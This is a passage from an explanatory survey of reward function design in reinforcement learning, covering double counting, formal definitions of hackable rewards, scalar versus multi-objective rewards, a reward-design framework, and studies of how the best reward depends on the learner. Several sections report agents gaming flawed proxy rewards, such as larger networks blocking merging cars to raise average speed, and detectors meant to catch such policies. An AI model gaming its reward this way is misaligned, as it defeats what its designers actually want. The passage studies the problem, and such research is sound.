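Double counting is harder to spot. Suppose one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs. Both cover damage to the car, but the designer can't drop either, since the first also covers injuries to people and the second also covers ordinary wear. A scrape that does $5,000 of damage to the car and nothing else gets a total penalty of $10,000. A crash that also does $500,000 of harm to other people gets a penalty of $510,000 instead of $505,000. The overlap doubles the penalty for the scrape but barely changes the penalty for the crash,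 so the car becomes too protective of its own bodywork. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to objects, and damage to the car, then removing the last part because the repair term already includes it.

### When leaving something out is safe

No reward function for driving will include everything, so designers need to know which omissions are harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition. They call a true reward and a written one hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

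J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ is the expected return under the true reward and J₂ is the expected return under the written reward. A tie under either reward does not count as a disagreement. If no pair of policies produces a disagreement, a learner can never make the true return worse by improving the written return.

In one example, a robot decides which of three rooms to clean. Each room has a true value, and the designer writes down a simpler set of values.

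| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Written values | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone scores higher than the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen alone |

Roughly, a designer can leave out details if together they matter no more than any single thing the written reward includes. In this example, a small change is enough to make a safe simplification unsafe. If the kitchen's true value rises from 2 to 3, using equal values is no longer safe.

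Even the safe examples become unsafe if the robot may choose at random. In the first row, suppose one robot always cleans only the kitchen, while another cleans only the attic half the time and nothing the other half. The first robot has a true return of 1 and a written return of 0. The second has a return of 0.5 under both rewards, so the written reward ranks it higher even though it cleans less on average.

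Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the agent can use any policy, including random ones, a written reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The proof is short for an agent that can toss a coin at the start of a run to choose between two policies.

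1. Suppose two rewards never disagree and neither is constant. Take one policy that is best under both and one that is worst under both. Let the agent follow the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, both returns rise steadily from their lowest values to their highest.
2. Any other policy has the same true return as the mixture at some λ = α, and the same written return as the mixture at some λ = β.
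3. If α is smaller than β, the mixture halfway between them has a higher true return than the policy but a lower written return. That would be a disagreement. The same argument rules out α larger than β.
4. So α = β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The result still holds if the designer considers only policies that are nearly optimal under the written reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. A better learning algorithm therefore doesn't remove the problem.

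For a finite list of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, the result is less bleak. Some unhackable reward that ranks the policies differently always exists, as long as the policies on the list don't all behave alike. Skalse and colleagues also ask when a true reward has a "simplification", meaning a written reward that turns some differences into ties but never reverses a preference or breaks an existing tie. Describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Let d be the number of independent directions in which these descriptions differ across the list, and let t be the number of independent directions in which tied policies differ from each other. A simplification that does more than make everything equal exists exactly when

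t ≤ d − 2

For the cleaning robot, d is 3, one direction for each room. With true values of 1, 1.5 and 2, no two sets of rooms tie, so t is 0 and a simplification exists, such as giving every room a value of 1. If the true values are 1, 1 and 1, the attic ties with the bedroom and the bedroom ties with the kitchen, so t is 2 and no further simplification is possible. The written values 1, 1, 0 were unhackable in that case, but they are not a simplification because they break the tie between the attic and the kitchen.

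A designer can use the condition to check whether a simplification exists, but not whether the reward they have written is safe. For that, they would have to compare their reward with the true reward across all the policies. This is quick for a robot with eight possible plans, but a car has too many policies to list. The comparison also requires the true reward, and a designer who could write that down would have little reason to use another one.

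A hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict", partly because it counts disagreements that a learner is unlikely to encounter. For example, a dishwashing robot won't solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters if its reward ranks that below washing a plate. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hand-written proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. In some published runs, the true return at first rises with the written one and then collapses, so a good result early in training is weak evidence that the reward is safe.

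A designer who can't guarantee that a reward ranks behaviour correctly can still estimate how often it gets the order wrong. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for search agents, which are language models that look up documents before answering a question. Its reward is the answer's score plus α times a score for progress in finding the right documents, with both scores between 0 and 1. With α = 0.25, a fully correct answer always beats a completely wrong one, because the wrong one can earn at most 0.25. But an answer that scores 0.4 after a perfect search earns 0.65, more than an answer that scores 0.6 after a useless one. Before any training with the combined reward, the paper tests several values of α on 3,840 saved runs and counts how often the bonus reverses the order of two runs. This takes little compute and no new training, but the agent may later find behaviour that the saved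 runs do not contain.

### Whether one number is enough

All these tests assume that a single number could capture what people want, but researchers also disagree about that. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger needs perception to recognise good nuts, memory to find the ones it has buried and social skill to stop others from stealing them. Silver and colleagues write that one reward signal "can represent weighted combinations of objectives" as well as attitudes to risk. They regard methods built for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

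In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that handles lists can handle it, while a method built for one reward cannot handle a longer list. They want agents to receive a separate reward for each objective and to combine those rewards according to what the user values.

Their main technical point is that a weighted sum cannot select some good compromises. Suppose a car can drive in three ways, scored here for speed and comfort:

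| Driving style | Speed | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 | 0 |
| Timid | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

Let the weight on speed be w and the weight on comfort be 1 − w. The balanced style always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5 for any w. A passenger who wants every trip to be tolerable in both speed and comfort would choose the balanced style, but a learner that maximizes a weighted sum never will.

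This example depends on judging each trip separately. If only the average over many trips matters, a car that alternates between aggressive and timid driving averages 5 on both counts and beats the balanced style. The example also depends on using a weighted sum, since a different single reward could favor the balanced style. A designer could give a reward at the end of each trip equal to the lower of the two scores, which would be 4 for the balanced style and 0 for the others. The state would have to include both running scores. This fix has limits, since Skalse and Abate showed that no single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by the lower of their two average scores.

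Vamplew and colleagues also object that one number cannot express strict priorities, such as safety first and speed only as a tie-breaker. That is true in general, but people rarely want strict priorities from a car. Every drive carries some risk of a collision, so putting safety strictly first would mean never driving. People who drive accept a small risk in exchange for getting somewhere, and a large but finite penalty for collisions can represent that trade-off.

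Their point about changing goals is stronger. An agent that has learned from a single total has no record of what each objective contributed, so it must learn again when the weights change. If the rewards are kept separate, the agent can learn about all of them at once and adapt almost immediately. Knox and colleagues see the same advantage for driving, where the price of fuel changes often. But separate rewards only postpone the choice of weights, which someone still has to make before the car drives.

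The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues say that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal", because many different rewards would require a squirrel to see, remember and plan. A car that learned to see, predict and steer from the CARLA reward would support their hypothesis, even though it would earn more reward by crashing halfway than by staying parked. Knowing that many rewards produce capable drivers doesn't much help a designer who needs the right trade-off between speed and collisions.

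### A procedure for choosing terms and weights

The driving study mostly explains how to find faults in an existing reward function. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, published by Di Yang Shi and Bradley Knox in August 2026, proposes a way to build one from a description of the task. It is meant for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning.

In the first step, the designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. Avoiding traffic and avoiding construction, for example, are both ways of saving time, while avoiding tolls is a way of saving money. The designer then chooses a measurement for each of these more basic objectives, such as trip length in seconds or cost in dollars. If a measurement is easy to game, the framework recommends using several.

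This step deals with some redundancy and discourages rewarding mere habits, but it still relies on judgement. The framework's example measures collisions by peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A heavy car loses little speed when it hits a pedestrian, so an emergency stop that saves the pedestrian might score worse on this measure than the collision would.

The second step removes measurements that others make unnecessary. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects, and assigns each variable a measurement cost. A variable counts as covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. The designer tries to cover every important variable at the lowest total cost.

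Suppose that average speed and route length are the only causes of both trip time and fuel use. Measuring speed and length costs 1 each, while measuring time and fuel costs 3 each. Selecting time and fuel would cost 6, but selecting speed and length costs only 2 and covers all four variables. For larger graphs, Shi and Knox treat each variable as a water pipe whose capacity equals its cost. The lowest-cost cover is the lowest-cost set of pipes that blocks all flow from the first causes to the important variables, and standard algorithms find it quickly.

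This works only if the graph is right. If traffic also affects trip time but is missing from the graph, speed limits and route length may seem to determine trip time when they do not. Shi and Knox assume that the designer can establish the causal relationships. For cases where some of the links or costs are unknown, they offer a rougher method for replacing expensive variables with cheaper causes.

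Even when the graph is right, a weighted sum can cover a variable without rewarding it correctly. Trip time, for example, is route length divided by speed, and no weighted sum of length and speed equals that ratio. Replacing outcomes with their causes also moves the reward back towards how the car drives and away from what the drive achieves, which Sutton and Barto warn against.

In the third step, the designer finds the weights by asking someone to choose between pairs of invented outcomes. Suppose the reward has two terms, minutes saved and dollars saved, and a minute is worth somewhere between $0 and $4. The first question is whether the person would rather save 10 minutes or $20, which tests a value of $2 a minute. If they choose the money, the value is between $0 and $2, and the next question tests $1. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions narrow it to less than half a cent.

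With more terms, the possible weights form a many-dimensional region, and each answer cuts away part of it. The algorithm picks each question so that the cut passes through a central point of the remaining region. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of terms, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the designer will accept. This addresses the lack of a common unit, because the answers show how much of one outcome a person would give up for another.

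Shi and Knox emphasise that the answers can never contradict each other, since each question concerns a choice that earlier answers have left open. But this also means the method cannot detect a mistake. If someone values a minute at $0.80 but mistakenly chooses the 10 minutes in the first question, the range becomes $2 to $4. Even if they answer every later question correctly, always choosing the money, the estimate will settle just above $2. Asking the first question again might reveal the error, but the method never repeats a question by design.

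People may also find the questions hard to answer when one outcome is far worse than the others. To set the crash penalty from the earlier example, someone would have to compare a collision with something like a million kilometres of completed trips. According to the framework, non-experts may struggle with unfamiliar hypotheticals, and rounding the numbers or making the examples more realistic could help.

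The procedure also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum. Shi and Knox defend this assumption because weighted sums are easy to interpret and their method of dividing the region requires them. They note that a designer can put nonlinear effects into the measurements themselves. The earlier driving study gives a case where that would be necessary. If success means reaching the destination without a collision, "arrived" and "no collision" have no separate values to add, so the designer must define a single variable for both. The first step of the procedure includes no guidance on when to do this.

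The paper proves that, under these assumptions, its algorithms find the minimum-cost cover and need few questions. It reports no experiments, so it doesn't compare the algorithms with hand-tuned rewards or test them with the non-experts meant to use them.

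## Why the best reward depends on the learner

Shi and Knox's procedure derives a reward from what people value, and it produces the same reward whichever algorithm will learn from it. This makes sense if the learner is sure to find the policy with the highest return. Real learners usually fall short of that return because they have limited time, memory and information, and the reward affects by how much.

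### A formula with the learner inside it

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, describe the reward design problem with four ingredients: an environment E, a set of candidate rewards, a learning algorithm A and a task metric F. Training A in E on a candidate reward R produces a policy:

π_R = A(E, R)

The best reward, R*, is the candidate for which F(π_R) is highest.

If the designer gives the learner more training time or a larger network, π_R can change for every candidate reward, and so can which one is best. The best reward can also change in this way under Singh and colleagues' definition of an optimal reward, which also counts mistakes made while learning.

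Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, notes that if the candidate rewards include the metric itself, the best candidate scores at least as well as the metric used directly as a reward. The two may tie, so whether a different reward helps depends on the learner.

### Searching 3,240 rewards

Singh and colleagues found the reward [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] for Hungry Thirsty by trying 3,240 candidates, each a list of four numbers between −1 and 1. They scored each candidate by how often Q-learning agents trained on it were not hungry. They tried several learning rates and exploration rates for each candidate and kept its best result, so they didn't reject any candidate merely because of poor settings.

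The metric used as a reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], belongs to a group of rewards that are positive when the agent is fed and zero otherwise. The best reward in this group did very poorly. Singh and colleagues presume this is because these rewards are never negative, so the agents lack the extra exploration that a penalty encourages, as in Koenig and Simmons's work.

Even with a small penalty for hunger, rewards that ignored thirst did worse than many that took it into account. Every reward that did better gave a hungry agent slightly more when it was not thirsty, and the best difference was 0.04 per step. A drink prevents thirst for about 10 steps on average, so it earns about 0.4 in extra reward, a little less than the 0.5 for a meal that leaves the agent neither hungry nor thirsty. The agent therefore learns that drinking is useful from the reward it gets at the water. With [0, 0, 1, 1], it learns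 this only after its estimates have spread back from the food, which may be 16 steps away. Some other rewards kept agents free of thirst far more often, but those agents spent so much time drinking that they ate less.

### Worms or fish

Sorg describes a task in which the best reward reverses as the agent's life gets longer. The agent moves around a 6 × 6 grid with an endless supply of worms in one corner and of fish in another on the same side. It can eat worms where it finds them, or carry one at a time to the fish as bait. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Eating worms is easy to learn, while learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps.

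Sorg searched for the best reward for each length of life from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, in intervals of 1,000:

| Length of life | Best reward for eating a worm | Best reward for eating a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 12,000 steps | Slightly positive | Zero |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 steps | High | Very negative |
| 26,000 steps or more | Very negative | High |

For a life of 20,000 steps, then, a designer who values a fish 25 times as much as a worm should punish the agent for eating fish. The two corners are at least five moves apart, so a round trip, including picking up the worm and eating the fish, takes at least 12 steps. If the agent needs 12,000 steps to learn this, a life of T steps yields at most (T − 12,000)/12 fish. Eating a worm on every step is worth 0.04T fish. The two values are equal at about 23,000 steps, and in a shorter life any time spent learning to fish is wasted.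 The switch came slightly later in the experiment, as one would expect given that the agent took a random action on one step in ten.

Sorg also varied how often the agent acted at random, and the switch to fishing came later as the rate rose. A random "eat" on the way to the fish uses up the bait. With six actions, this ruins at least 8% of trips if the agent has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, and at least 35% if the chance is 50%. The exploration rate is a setting of the learner, unrelated to the value of fish, but it affects which reward is best.

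For comparison, Sorg trained agents on the designer's own values, adding whatever constant worked best so that these agents could benefit from penalties too. These agents switched to fishing only when their lives lasted about 40,000 steps or more. In a 30,000-step life, an agent with the best reward would fish, while one with the designer's values would still eat worms.

### Limits that more training does not remove

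A longer life eventually solves the fishing problem, but Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied agents whose limits remain however long they train. Their agents hunted for worms in three short dead-end corridors. There was only one worm at a time, at the end of a corridor, and after the agent ate it, another appeared at the end of one of the other two.

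In the first experiment, the agent knew where the worm was but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, from 0 to 9. It sometimes needed to look 8 steps ahead to find a plan that ended in a meal. If the reward is 1 for a worm and 0 otherwise, an agent that looks 3 steps ahead and is farther than that from the worm expects 0 from every action and moves at random. Sorg and colleagues added a second term:

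R = a × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this state. The second term is 0.5 if that was 2 steps ago and 0.9 if it was 10 steps ago. The agent therefore moves systematically through the corridors until a worm comes within range.

Sorg and colleagues searched for the best a and b at each planning depth. An agent using the resulting reward never did worse than one using the metric at the same depth, and at some depths it matched or beat an agent that used the metric and looked two steps farther ahead. The new reward made no difference at depth 0, where the agent does not plan, or at depth 8 and above, where the metric already led to the best behaviour.

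In the second experiment, the agent could plan ahead without limit, but it could see the worm only when standing on it, and it kept no record of where it had looked. The table converts the average rates into worms per 200,000 steps, the length of each run.

| Agent | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Metric as the reward | About 2 |
| Random actions | About 1,200 |
| Best reward found (a = 0.147, b = 0.989) | About 14,900 |
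| Agent that tracks where it has already looked | About 23,100 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one acting at random. Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that it got stuck because its model of the world wrongly predicted food where it had found food before. The second reward term kept it searching even though the model never improved. They add that potential-based shaping could not have done this, because its influence fades as the agent learns, and this agent has to keep exploring for its whole life.

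A reward that compensates for a weakness in the learner can also work in more than one environment. Sorg and colleagues tested an agent on two maps, each with a feature its model could not represent. One map had a dark room with two cells the agent could not tell apart, and the other had a fan that blew it away from the worm. The best reward for each map penalised the agent for entering places where its model predicted badly. A single reward with rounded weights came within about 3% of the best possible score on both maps, while the metric, used as the reward, scored only 15% of the best possible on the first and 41% on the second. Sorg and colleagues designed both maps themselves and call this a small, preliminary illustration.

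They conjecture that an unlimited learner would gain nothing from a reward other than the metric, because it could maximise the metric directly. They do not prove this, but the result at depth 8 fits it. If they are right, a separate reward becomes less useful as learners improve.

### Stronger learners and flawed rewards

In all these experiments, the researchers chose each reward by its score on the metric, so a reward that led to bad behaviour would have been rejected. Designers often have no such test. They write a proxy, train one learner on it, and later replace the learner with a better one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when the proxy stays fixed and the learner gets stronger.

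"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" reports experiments with nine pairs of rewards, each consisting of a "true" reward and a flawed proxy for it. Agents trained on the proxy, and their results were measured with the true reward. The proxies had three kinds of flaws. A misweighted proxy covers the right concerns in the wrong proportions. A proxy with an "ontological" flaw uses a different measurement for the same idea. A proxy with a flaw of scope measures the right thing over too small an area.

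| Environment | Proxy's flaw | Kind | Did larger networks lower the true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Ontological | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |
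| COVID policy | Penalises harm to health too little | Weights | No |
| COVID policy | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid (an Atari game) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No |
| Insulin dosing | Measures medical risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

Pan and colleagues made the learners stronger mainly by enlarging their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. In the five harmful cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

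The clearest case is a highway with a side road joining it. The agent controls the joining cars, and the proxy rewards the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger ones stopped the joining cars before they reached the highway. Suppose 19 cars on the highway travel at 25 metres per second while one car merges at 20, and at 30 if that car stays put. Over a kilometre, with a 10-minute wait for the blocked car, the averages are:

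| Behaviour | Average speed | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | 24.75 m/s | 40.5 s |
| Block the joining car | 28.5 m/s | 61.7 s |

The proxy improves by 15% while the average trip takes half as long again.

In some of the other cases, whether the larger networks did worse depends on what one counts as the true reward. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because restrictions without visible illness may cause unrest, but a public health official might disagree. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra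 units. The larger networks used so much more insulin that their treatment cost more overall, but a patient who wants the lowest risk would still prefer it.

A flawed proxy can also become harmless, or even useful, with a stronger learner. In Riverraid, the agent flies a plane along a river, and one proxy rewarded it for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points in the game. (Some agents instead exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start, where it could not crash.)

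Making a learner stronger in ways other than enlarging its network can also lower the true reward. In the traffic simulation, letting the agent control its acceleration more finely left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing for infection, which gave the COVID agent better information, tended to lower the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, with the proxy that undervalued smooth movement, larger networks had caused no harm, but with longer training the true reward rose at first and then fell.

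### Why early results can mislead

Checking whether a proxy reward correlates with the true reward is an unreliable way to catch a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation across 30 runs of a policy, both very early in training and when the proxy reward was highest. In most cases it was clearly positive even though the agent was hacking the reward. It was lower late in training than early on, so checking a policy early in training gives too favourable a result. The check still has some value, because the most highly correlated pairs of proxy and true rewards did not lead to hacking.

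*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which is about rewards learned from people's preferences, uses a formula that helps explain how this can happen:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is what people actually want, s is something irrelevant that the reward also happens to favour, and α is the share of the reward that is sound. Take α = 0.5 and four possible behaviours:

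| Behaviour | q | s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Good | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Exploit | 0.2 | 1 | 0.60 |

The reward looks perfect with a weak learner that can manage only the first three behaviours, because r ranks those three in the same order as q. When a stronger learner discovers the fourth, the reward rises from 0.40 to 0.60 and the true value falls from 0.8 to 0.2. This fall can't be predicted from the first three behaviours, which may be why some of the changes Pan and colleagues saw were so sudden.

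Their results date from 2022 and come from nine proxies they designed themselves, some tested with very small networks. In one traffic task, the policy they trusted as a safe baseline had a single layer of four units. The experiments show that a stronger learner can make a flawed reward fail, but not how often this happens in practice or which kinds of flaw are most dangerous. One of the four misweighted proxies did harm, as did three of the four ontological ones. This suggests that ontological flaws are more dangerous, but eight cases are far too few to establish it.

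*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) still found high-scoring behaviour that nobody wanted, though it did not test how this varies with learner strength. It examined 67 policies for simulated humanoid robots that were supposed to walk or crawl. Nine of them earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the two raters, both researchers on the project, judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand that earned comparable scores by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place, so the reward had these loopholes whether or not a particular learner found them.

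### Changing the learner after testing

The experiments by Sorg and by Pan and colleagues both suggest that the reward should move closer to the metric as the learner improves, even though a reward that departed from the metric helped in Sorg's and hurt in Pan's. A weak learner may need extra incentives and may be unable to exploit their flaws, but as it improves, it needs the incentives less and has more ways to exploit them.

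A reward that is ideal for one learner can therefore be bad for another. If the fishing agent lives for 20,000 steps, a designer who tests it will correctly choose a reward that punishes eating fish. If the agent later gets 50,000 steps, that reward will keep it eating worms, for a total of at most 2,000, when it could earn up to about 3,170 by fishing. In the corridors, the reward for repeating an action from two steps earlier is 0.49, more than three times the 0.147 for having eaten. That suits an agent that has to search blindly, but it would give an agent that could see the worm little reason to go straight to it.

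A successful test shows only that a reward works with the learner tested. A designer who then enlarges the network, trains for longer or adds a better sensor has a new reward design problem and needs to check the behaviour again. Booth and colleagues' experiments suggest that the same concern applies to switching algorithms, because designers may overfit a reward by tuning it too closely to one learner.

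Checking again is difficult when the designer cannot measure the true reward. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller policy that people had already judged acceptable. They tested several detectors on five tasks and measured how often each gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. The best result on any task was about 89%, but every detector they reported fell below 60% on at least one task.

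## How experts design rewards by trial and error

In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of practitioners had refined their latest reward by trial and error. The 24 respondents were from universities and large companies, and all had designed a reward in the past year. Respondents could give several answers about how they chose the first version; 15 said they used intuition about how the agent would learn, 15 used a reward somebody else had written, and only 10 used a performance objective for the task. To judge a reward, 18 watched the agent after training, 15 plotted a performance metric, and 2 scored example runs.

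Knox and colleagues found the same practice in research on self-driving cars. Eight teams described how they had designed the reward functions in their papers, and all eight had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its terms or weights by hand until the car learned to drive acceptably.

Knox and colleagues object that a problem statement should not change to suit one attempt at solving the problem. They also suspect that designers train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning, and so use the reward in conditions they never tested. They accept trial and error only for tuning a separate shaping reward, or when watching an agent changes the designer's understanding of the task. For example, when the Jetbots drove in reverse, somebody had to decide whether that was acceptable.

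### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues borrow the idea of overfitting from supervised learning, where a model can match its training examples closely and do worse on new ones. A reward r₁ is overfitted to the conditions D₁ if some other reward r₂ does worse there but better across a wider range of conditions D:

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁), but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

Here M(r, D) is the average task metric of agents trained on reward r under conditions D, which include the algorithm, its settings and the environment.

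Overfitting can distort research as well as products. Suppose a team adds a new component to an algorithm, tunes the reward with the component on, and then turns the component off to see whether it helped. If performance drops, the component may be useful, or the reward may just suit the version of the algorithm it was tuned on.

To measure the problem, Booth and colleagues returned to Hungry Thirsty, the gridworld where an agent must drink before it can eat. They built reward functions by giving each of the four situations one of nine values between −1 and 1, and kept the 5,196 that did not plainly reward the wrong behaviour. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each one for 2,000 runs and counted the steps on which the agents were not hungry, including those in the early runs when the agents were still making mistakes. They repeated this with other discount factors and another learning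 rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts an estimate.

Some rewards worked well with one discount factor and poorly with another. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] (for hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither) averaged about 94,000 fed steps over training with a discount factor of 0.8 but only about 13,000 with 0.99. A likely reason is that losing 1 on every step adds up to −5 with a discount factor of 0.8 and −100 with 0.99. If an agent's value estimates start near 0, they have much farther to fall with 0.99, and until they do, the agent keeps favoring actions it has tried less often.

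The reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] instead failed at the lower discount factor, with about 99,000 fed steps at 0.99 but 10,000 at 0.5. The learner explains little of this failure, because the best policy at 0.5 is never to drink. An agent that stays hungry and thirsty forever has a return of −0.05 × 2 = −0.1. If it drinks and walks 5 steps to the food, it loses about 0.2 on the way, and all the meals that follow add less than 0.02 after discounting.

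Changing the discount factor can change which behaviour is best, so a drop in score after such a change is weak evidence of overfitting to a learner. Changing the learning rate does not change the best policy, but it still made a large difference to the scores of some rewards. For example, [−0.5, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] averaged about 78,000 fed steps with a learning rate of 0.05 and 28,000 with 0.25.

### Comparing the rankings

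These are extreme cases, picked from thousands. To see how common the problem is, Booth and colleagues ranked all the rewards by score under each set of conditions and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. It takes every pair of rewards and checks whether two rankings put the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

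If one learner ranks three rewards A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ = 1/3. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0. (Booth and colleagues used a version that adjusts for ties.)

They also compared four algorithms, three of which use neural networks. Training one agent with a neural network algorithm takes 3 to 11 minutes. Training ten agents for each of the 5,196 rewards, one at a time, would take more than 100 days even with the fastest of the three. They instead used 107 rewards that people wrote in the study described below, all of which are correct when the food and water are close together.

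| Rewards | Conditions compared | τ | Pairs in the same order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
| 5,196 | Discount 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 5,196 | Discount 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| 5,196 | Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 | 63% |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 | 57% |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 | 50% |
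| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 | 48% |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 | 47% |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 | 46% |

A designer who knew which of two rewards worked better with PPO could do no better than chance at guessing which worked better with DDQN. The rankings of rewards agreed most between PPO and A2C, which makes sense because both algorithms adjust the policy directly. But the rankings for DDQN and Q-learning did not agree at all, even though DDQN is a neural-network version of Q-learning.

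For both PPO and A2C, none of the 106 alternatives that people had written outperformed the task metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1], which is the reward that follows Sutton and Barto's advice.

Some of the disagreement between rankings is probably noise. Each score averages only ten agents, and each agent gets its own corners for the food and water, so a reward can rank highly because its agents were lucky. With DDQN, the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored about 232,000 in the original test but about 139,000 when Booth and colleagues repeated it with 30 agents. Two rankings made under identical conditions would also disagree somewhat, and that amount of disagreement would be the right baseline for the table.

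Booth and colleagues retested the leading Q-learning rewards with 1,000 agents each, which removes most of the effect of chance. The scores below are the midpoints of the ranges they report.

| Conditions | Winner of the original search | Its score in the retest | Score of [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.99, learning rate 0.05 | [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 98,000 | 98,000 |
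| Discount 0.8, learning rate 0.05 | [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] | 88,000 | 107,000 |
| Discount 0.5, learning rate 0.05 | [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 99,000 | 101,000 |
| Discount 0.99, learning rate 0.25 | [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | 77,000 | 54,000 |

The original search had found a different winner for each of the three discount factors, but in the retest a single reward matched or beat the winner at each one. When the learning rate changed, that reward clearly lost. A reward can therefore hold up under some changes, but the low correlations mean that a good result under one set of conditions is weak evidence about another. A designer who wants a robust reward has to test it under several.

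### An hour with thirty experts

Booth and colleagues also watched people design rewards. They gave 30 participants from four American universities an hour each to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could. Every participant had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in their research or passed a course that covered it in depth. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, and talked aloud as they worked. They saw graphs of the task metric and the return for each run, and a map of where the agent spent its time. Five minutes before the end, they submitted their best combination, and the ten with the best agents would earn a $10 bonus.

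The first 12 participants used the 6 × 6 grid. They struggled so much that the researchers gave the other 18 the 4 × 4 version.

To check a submitted reward, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for it without training an agent, using the participant's own discount factor. They then compared that policy's score on the task metric with that of the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners (4 of 12 on the large grid and 10 of 18 on the small one). So 16 participants (53%) submitted a reward that described the wrong task in at least one layout, which no learning algorithm could have fixed.

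Some participants may never have seen the reward fail. The food and water can occupy the corners in 12 ways, and in 4 of these they are opposite each other. A participant who trained only three agents had about a 30% chance ((2/3)³) of never getting an opposite-corner layout.

All but one participant (97%) shaped the reward, even though every available algorithm could learn directly from the task metric. Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. Half of the participants pointed out a specific error before at least one of their changes. For example, P5 noticed that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty also penalised the agent for walking back to the water. Others guessed, such as P28, who chose clear values for the best and worst situations and then gave another situation "some arbitrary small value".

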